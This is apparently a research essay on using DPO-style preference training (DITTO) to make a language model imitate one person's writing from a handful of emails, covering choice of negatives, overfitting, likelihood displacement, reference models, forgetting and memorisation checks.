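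Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of pairs whose losing response came from the model being trained. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4% but lowered TruthfulQA by about two points. Using 20% brought no further gain. When the winning responses were poor, the same 10% raised AlpacaEval 2 by only 1.9 points.

For someone with seven emails, this suggests spending time on the emails before the negatives. But the near-equivalence with SFT may not hold for so few texts. Pan and colleagues had thousands of winners, and a weak tie to the reference model could matter far more with only seven.

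### The model's own samples or another model's

The DPO loss doesn't depend on where the two responses came from. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage, because it allows training on another model's output. But that output may teach the model less than its own would.

*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pairs generated by a smaller model, aya-3B. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the starting model, and often barely changed or fell slightly. Training on pairs generated by EuroLLM improved scores in 10 of 14 settings. The aya-3B pairs still worked better with DPO than with SFT. Because the experiment replaced the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones, it doesn't isolate the effect of taking negatives from another model.

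Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the answer depends on the model. They trained three models with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's existing responses or on pairs sampled from the model itself, with the same automatic judge labelling both. These are the changes in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percentage points:

| | Existing responses | Model's own responses |
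|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr 7B, after a first round on existing responses | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Chen and colleagues started SPIN from the same version of Zephyr used in this experiment. The model gained more from other models' responses at first, and more from its own once it had trained on those responses. Sun and colleagues propose that a model needs varied examples early in training and high-quality ones later, when it can produce them itself.

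In their experiment, a weak model's own samples also had to serve as winners, which limited what it could learn. DITTO avoids this problem in most of its comparisons, where the winner is the person's text. In its intermodel comparisons, however, the winner is also a model sample, and there isn't even an automatic judge to decide which of the two samples is better.

### Negatives the model did not write

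Other people's emails could also serve as negatives. The reward would then be the log of the ratio of the person's probability of writing a text to other people's, so it would measure how the person differs from other people rather than from the model. Suppose the starting model opens 60% of its emails with "I hope this message finds you well", while the person and everyone else do so 2% of the time. With other people's emails as negatives, the ratio for that opening would be 1, so even an exact solution would leave the model using it 60% of the time. With the model's own emails as negatives and β set to 1, the rate would fall to 2%.

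Other people's texts might still be useful as a small share of the negatives, to teach a model that already sounds human to sound like a particular person. One could test this on CMCC, because several of its authors wrote on the same topics.

A stronger model's drafts are more promising as negatives when the person has edited them. In the user study by Shaikh and colleagues, DITTO trained on the finished emails but didn't use the GPT-4 drafts. Pairing each finished email with its draft would record a choice the person actually made, and so provide new information about their taste, which the model's own samples can't do.

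Some edits would make poor pairs. One participant replaced a tidy draft recommending *Inception* with a breathless email about *Tenet*, so the pair would teach the model to prefer a film as well as a style. Another kept the subject line and greeting of a request to a faculty member but cut the general compliments and asked which colleagues were taking students. That pair isolates the participant's preferences much better. The drafts would still contain GPT-4's faults, which may differ from those of the Mistral model that DITTO trains.

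A program could also damage the person's emails, for example by shuffling their sentences, much as D-REX adds noise to a clone's actions. Damaged emails would have the weaknesses of both the gibberish and the near-copy, since the model would rarely write them and they would share most of their words with the originals. Asking the model to rewrite each email in its default style should work better, because the rewrite would keep the content and change the wording throughout. If the email named the landlord, the rewrite would too, so training would be less likely to reward the model for supplying names that the prompt doesn't contain.

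Finally, a loss can compare the demonstration with all ten replies at once instead of in separate pairs:

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y^E)}}{e^{r(x,y^E)} + \sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With unlimited data, the best reward is still the log of the density ratio, but the loss concentrates more on the replies with the highest implicit rewards. If the email and one reply both have a reward of 0.5 and the other nine replies have −1.0, that one reply gets 33% of the downward push, compared with 23% when the loss averages over separate pairs. It is uncertain whether this helps. Pan and colleagues cite experiments by Khaki and colleagues (2024) in which choosing the loser at random worked about as well as choosing the worst of several replies.

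## Overfitting to a few examples

One of the same seven emails is the preferred reply in about nine out of ten comparisons, whichever replies serve as negatives. Training for long enough would teach the model to recite these emails, so DITTO has to stop well before its loss reaches the minimum.

### What a perfect match would look like

The convergence results assumed unlimited demonstrations. With only seven emails, each answering a different prompt, a model that matched the demonstrations exactly would reproduce the boiler email every time it was given the boiler prompt. In DITTO's user study, participants wrote two demonstrations for each training prompt, so a model that matched them exactly would write each one half the time.

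DITTO's frozen reference doesn't change this limit. The resting point is a power of the reference model's probability for a reply times a power of the person's, so it is zero whenever the person's probability is zero, whatever β is. With seven training prompts, the loss also has no term for an eighth, so the model's reply to an eighth prompt depends on when training stops and on how changes made for the seven carry over through the shared weights.

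Reciting a whole email would take a much lower loss than the 1.00 or so at which DITTO's SFT stage stops. For a 150-token email, the average loss per token translates into these probabilities:

| Average loss per token | Probability of writing the whole email |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | about 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 0.10 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 0.01 | 22% |

Short phrases are much easier to repeat than whole emails. At a loss of 1.00, a typical run of four tokens has a probability of about 2%, and a favourite sign-off will have a much higher probability. Reused phrases should therefore appear long before copied emails do.

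### How often the model trains on each email

Over DITTO's 40 updates, each of the seven emails is the preferred text in about 123 comparisons, which involve 40 different replies. Sampling more replies would add variety only to the rejected texts.

SPIN uses each of its 50,000 demonstrations 14 times, about a ninth as often as DITTO. Each demonstration appears twice in the first round and four times in each of the next three, because those rounds pair it with two replies and make two passes over the data.

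The number of exposures doesn't measure how much each one changes the model. Shaikh and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a gradual warm-up over the first ten updates, the whole comparison stage can move a weight by about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. A single SFT update at its peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ can move it almost as far. So each of the 123 exposures changes the weights very little, and most of the change probably happens during SFT.

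Even so, win rates fell when Shaikh and colleagues went beyond six rounds of sampling. At ten updates per round, that is more than 60 updates and 185 exposures per email. They think overfitting is the likely cause. The lower win rate can't confirm this, because it could also come from intermodel comparisons in the wrong order or a fall in the probability of the emails themselves.

### A response that always wins

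The KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near the reference model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland et al., 2024) shows that it fails to do this when one response always beats another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the loser. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β), so the loser's probability falls to zero however large β is.

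Small datasets make this more likely. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time. If a dataset contains three judgements of that pair, all three will favour the same answer in just over half of cases. Training then treats an 80% preference as a certainty. DITTO's labels are always this one-sided, because the method automatically ranks the demonstrated email above the model's samples.

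For pairs like these, β affects how quickly training slows down but not where it would end. The loss can still fall however small the σ factor becomes, so a longer run would widen the gap between the two texts' log-probabilities.

This also limits the reward interpretation, since the model learns a finite reward only because training stops before the emails' lead grows without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback suffers less from this problem because its separate reward model underfits preferences that are certain, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, but early stopping can also keep the rewards finite.

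Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a fixed target. If one response always wins, the best policy raises its log-probability relative to the other response's by exactly 1/(2β) compared with the reference model. With β at 0.05, that is 10. In the earlier example, the reference model gave the boiler email a log-probability of −208 and its own reply −120, a gap of 88. IPO would stop once the gap had shrunk to 78, whereas the DPO loss would keep falling until the email was certain. SPIF's fixed reward targets work similarly.

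A bounded loss may not matter much in so short a run. Shaikh and colleagues report that the choice of preference optimisation method had little effect on DITTO's results, which would make sense if 40 small updates end before the losses diverge much from one another.

Another proposal changes the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) argues that DPO over-optimises despite its KL term, and so needs more data than it should. The paper's method uses the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, while the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that ratio. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the resulting algorithm is provably robust to over-optimisation. That guarantee assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it may not hold when the person's emails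 win every comparison.

### When the email becomes less likely

DPO can also fail in the opposite way, by making the winning text less likely, because its loss depends only on the gap between winner and loser. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

They reproduced it in a very small experiment. Three models learned to answer a single prompt with one token, starting with one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers. DPO then trained each model to prefer one answer to another. These are the largest falls in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

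| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% |

Some of the lost probability went to harmless variants, such as "yes" without a capital letter. But when the two answers had similar meanings, it often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. In a larger test, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

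Displacement tends to be worse when the model represents the winner and loser in similar ways. To measure this, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors at each position of a response, with total H⁺ for the winner and H⁻ for the loser. Their score is

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

The pairs with high scores contributed most to displacement. The same danger appears in the earlier example with exclamation marks, where using a near-copy of the email as the negative made the email less likely.

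A long reply can also have a high score because the totals grow with length. If a 150-token email and a 300-token reply had the same average vector v, the score would be 22,500 times the squared length of v, but it would be zero if the reply were also 150 tokens. A model that writes longer emails than the person does could produce riskier negatives than its wording alone suggests.

Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. DITTO could similarly sample a few extra replies and discard those with the highest scores. Discarding the email from a high-scoring pair would lose one of DITTO's seven demonstrations, but each email can be paired with many other replies.

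Very unlikely negatives also cause problems. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the late decline in the winner's probability to a "squeezing effect". Lowering one token's probability has to raise others, and a gradient step raises each other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

Suppose the model is choosing a sign-off near the end of a losing reply. The person prefers "Cheers". The table shows what happens after one gradient step of size 1 against either a rare or a common sign-off:

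| | Best | Thanks | Cheers | Sincerely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.0% | 30.0% | 9.9% | 0.10% |
| After lowering "Sincerely" | 68.0% | 25.2% | 6.8% | 0.02% |
| After lowering "Best" | 43.8% | 44.1% | 11.9% | 0.11% |

Lowering the probability of the rare sign-off makes "Cheers" less likely, even though the loss does not penalize it, while lowering the probability of the common one makes "Cheers" more likely. Part of this effect cancels at the start of a reply, where the winner and loser share the same context, but the cancellation stops once their contexts differ. A change near the end of the model's reply can then affect, through the shared weights, how the model would end the person's email.

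As training continues, the losing texts become less likely under the model, so each further step against them has a stronger squeezing effect. DPO's σ factor should counter this, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that the factor is often too weak to suppress the gradient from easy negatives.

Fresh samples seldom cause squeezing. Replayed samples help prevent old faults from returning, but they can cause squeezing because they may have become unlikely under the current policy. To avoid both kinds of failure, a negative should be likely under the current policy but clearly different from the email, which leaves a fairly narrow range to choose from.

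Negatives may still help the model on new prompts. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's updates into a part that raises the probability of winners and a part that lowers the probability of losers. On prompts like those in training, the winners mainly determined the final model. On prompts unlike them, the losers clearly influenced the model later in training. The paper suggests that this may be partly why DPO generalises better than SFT. If so, part of DITTO's advantage could come from removing some of the model's general habits, and the effect would take time to appear.

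### Freezing or replacing the reference

The largest drop in DITTO's ablations came from replacing the reference model in every round, as SPIN does. The win rate on CMCC fell from 70.1% to 45.8%. With ten authors, this 24.3-point drop would be significant at the 5% level even if its standard deviation across authors were 34 points. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that replacing the reference model leads to overfitting.

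The σ factor is a plausible explanation. Suppose training raised the boiler email's log-probability from −150 to −1.5, so that the model recited it 22% of the time, while the replies' log-probabilities stayed the same. With a frozen reference and β at 0.05, the email's lead would reach 7.4 and the factor would fall to about 0.0006. If the same change happened over four equal rounds, each with a new reference, the lead would return to zero at the start of each round and the factor would never fall below 0.13. The model would end up reciting the email either way if training continued long enough, but the last part of the increase would be much slower with the frozen reference.

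DITTO's run is too short to cover that distance, so the example can explain the direction of the result better than its size. Replacing the reference may also contribute to the drop. It gives every replayed pair full weight again, including pairs with old replies that have become rare, and this could increase squeezing.

SPIN replaces its reference model every round and improves on general benchmarks. Its far larger dataset could explain why its results differ from DITTO's. With 50,000 demonstrations, a general change in how the model answers lowers the loss on many more texts than memorising any one of them would. But SPIN and DITTO also differ in learning rate, β, replies per prompt, updates per round and the test used to measure success.

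Neither paper's experiments isolate the effect of data size. Chen and colleagues trained SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 examples and found that scores rose with dataset size, but they did this only in the first round, before they first replaced the reference. Even their smallest dataset was 2,000 times as large as DITTO's. Shaikh and colleagues compared frozen and updated references only with seven texts per author. A useful experiment would be to train both versions on 7, 70, 700 and 7,000 texts of the same kind, with everything else held constant, and find the size at which the updated reference performs as well as the frozen one.

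### How many demonstrations, and how similar

More demonstrations should make memorisation harder, but DITTO's gains soon levelled off. Compared with training on one text, the average win rate rose by a relative 5% with two texts, 11.9% with three and 15.4% with seven. Three texts therefore gave most of the measured gain from adding texts, at least with this model and this judge.

The comparison also changes the number of negatives, from 40 model replies with one demonstration to 280 with seven. More negatives per demonstration improved DITTO in a separate experiment, so some of the gain from extra emails may have come from the extra replies. Each email is also repeated more when there are fewer of them. If the number of updates stayed at 40, a single email would be the preferred reply in 864 comparisons, compared with 123 for each of seven. The model trained on one email was still only about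 13% worse in relative terms, which suggests that heavy repetition at such a low learning rate is less damaging than the count implies.

Demonstrations that resemble each other may work better. Shaikh and colleagues had a language model rate the cohesiveness of each author's texts from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with DITTO's improvement over putting the texts in a prompt. The correlation was 0.42, so cohesiveness would account for about 18% of the variation in improvement between authors. Even if the calculation covered all 20 authors, the p-value would be about 0.07, so the evidence is weak at best.

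The correlation doesn't show whether the model learned an author's style or memorised phrases. A consistent author's style may be easier to learn because the examples don't conflict. But an author whose training texts are all alike probably writes similar test texts, so a model that reuses phrases from training would score well too.

Shaikh and colleagues suggest sorting a larger collection by style and training a separate adapter, a small set of added weights, on each group. This would avoid mixed or missing styles for someone who writes to both friends and lawyers. With only seven emails, each group would contain three or four, about where the gains began to level off. The user would also need to choose the right adapter for each new email.

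### Forgetting other abilities

Training on emails can make a model worse at unrelated tasks. Shaikh and colleagues noticed that DITTO models often refused to write programs, with answers such as "I have no idea how to write code." They used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, to test a model trained on one CMCC author's emails. The share of problems solved on the first attempt fell from 31% to 13%.

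Some of this fall may come from imitation rather than lost knowledge. A student who writes blog posts might well say that they can't program, and a model trained to sound like that student could refuse problems it can still solve. Counting refusals separately from failed programs would show how much each contributes to the fall.

Switching off the adapter fixes both problems, because DITTO leaves the original weights unchanged. Shaikh and colleagues showed the original model the demonstrations and each new task, then asked it whether to use the specialised or the general model. This routing brought the HumanEval score back to 31%. Programming problems are very different from a student's emails, so this was an easy test of the router. An email to the landlord that includes a calculation of overpaid rent would need both the person's style and the general model's arithmetic.

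DPO's link to the reference model gives these other abilities little direct protection. The implicit rewards compare the trained model with the reference model only on replies to the training prompts, and none of the seven email prompts involves code. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) found a similar weakness with a much larger preference dataset. DPO and IPO lowered scores on commonsense and maths tests unrelated to the preferences, while a method with an explicit penalty for departing from the reference model kept its scores. DITTO could add such a penalty on coding or general questions, but this would take more computation.

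Since 2025, researchers have argued that a model forgets less when it trains on text it has written. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to demonstrations. In its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the question and a demonstration of how to answer it, while the student receives only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's.

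Shenfeld and colleagues show that this is equivalent to maximising an implicit reward,

$$r(x,y,c) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)},$$

where c is the demonstration. It is another log density ratio, with the model that has seen the demonstration in place of the person. The reward can be high for an answer that differs from the demonstration, provided that seeing the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. DITTO's labels, in contrast, favour the exact text of the email over every reply.

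The teacher also stays closer to the original model. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 42% of examples and the teacher solved all of them. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the demonstrations with SFT.

SDFT learned three skills better than SFT did while largely preserving scores on six general benchmarks. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, SFT's performance on each skill fell once training moved to the next, whereas SDFT kept the earlier ones. In another experiment, the models learned about natural disasters that had happened after their original training:

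| | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

To test whether the teacher alone explained the gains, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on answers written by the teacher. These students did better than those trained with ordinary SFT but worse than those trained with SDFT, so training on the student's own answers also helped. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar comparison on programming, with a teacher that sees feedback such as error messages. Models trained with SFT on the teacher's successful answers learned less of the new task and forgot more of the old ones than those trained on their own answers.

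Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some forgetting remains. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) still calls nearly seamless learning without forgetting a claim made for these methods. SDFT also took about four times as long to train as SFT.

These results don't show that DITTO forgets less than SFT. DITTO samples its negatives from the current model, but it still tries to raise the probability of the person's texts, and its first update can match SFT's direction on average. Shaikh and colleagues measured forgetting only for DITTO, so their HumanEval result provides no comparison with SFT either. Running HumanEval on the SFT baseline would show whether DITTO forgets less on that test.

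SDFT may not suit personal style, because its teacher can only be as good as the model is with a demonstration in its prompt. In DITTO's benchmark, Mistral with seven texts in its prompt did clearly worse than SFT on both collections. A student trained to match such a teacher would probably produce a weak imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but about four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. They linked this trend to larger models learning better from examples in a prompt.

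They also report that SDFT struggled to make large changes to how a model writes, such as teaching it to reason step by step before answering. Dropping a model's default email style could be such a change. The student also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for a teacher that was given a text. In an email, such a phrase would stand out as much as the clichés DITTO was meant to remove. Ignoring the first few tokens in the loss mostly removed these phrases.

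### Checking a trained model for overfitting

Win rates alone can't reveal memorisation, and Shaikh and colleagues don't report how much their models copied or what probability the models assigned to the authors' unseen texts. If an author often reuses a phrase, the judge would rate a model's output as more like the author's when it copies that phrase from the training texts.

The simplest check for memorisation is to search the model's answers to new prompts for long word sequences from the seven emails. Some overlap is normal because people repeat themselves, so the right baseline is the overlap between the person's other emails and the same seven. If the model's answers overlap much more than that, it has probably memorised phrases. Names, dates and places are worth searching for separately, since a single copied detail can matter more than a copied greeting.

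A search for exact phrases will miss content that the model copies in different words. In DITTO's user study, one participant's demonstration was about a summer mentorship programme and asked a faculty member which colleagues were taking students. The test prompt asked for an email requesting undergraduate mentorship opportunities and didn't mention summer. DITTO's email asked about opportunities "this summer" and which programmes were still accepting applications. The wording is mostly new, but the season and the idea of asking who has openings may come from the demonstration. Asking for several emails on the new topic would show whether such details recur.

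A second check compares the loss on the training emails with the loss on unseen ones. Someone with seven emails can train on six, measure the average loss per token on the seventh, and repeat, holding out each email in turn. At DITTO's reported speed, seven runs take about an hour and three-quarters. The loss on the unseen email should fall at first. If it starts to rise while the loss on the other six keeps falling, the model is fitting details that don't carry over, and training should stop near the point where the unseen email's loss was lowest. The same measurements would also reveal likelihood displacement, because the loss on the training emails would rise even as the DPO loss fell.

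Held-out loss can mislead when the goal is to write emails the person would like. If the person writes in two styles, a model that mostly uses one will assign low probability to unseen emails in the other, even though everything it writes might be acceptable. It is therefore best to read the model's output as well as measuring the loss.

The test prompts matter too. Shaikh and colleagues sometimes trained and tested on quite different tasks, such as training on an email about a film and testing on one about a recipe, but they didn't break down win rates by how much the prompts differed. If a model trained on emails to a landlord does much better than SFT on another such email but no better on a condolence note, it has learned more about landlord emails than about the person. Adding a few programming or arithmetic questions to the same test would show what the model has forgotten.
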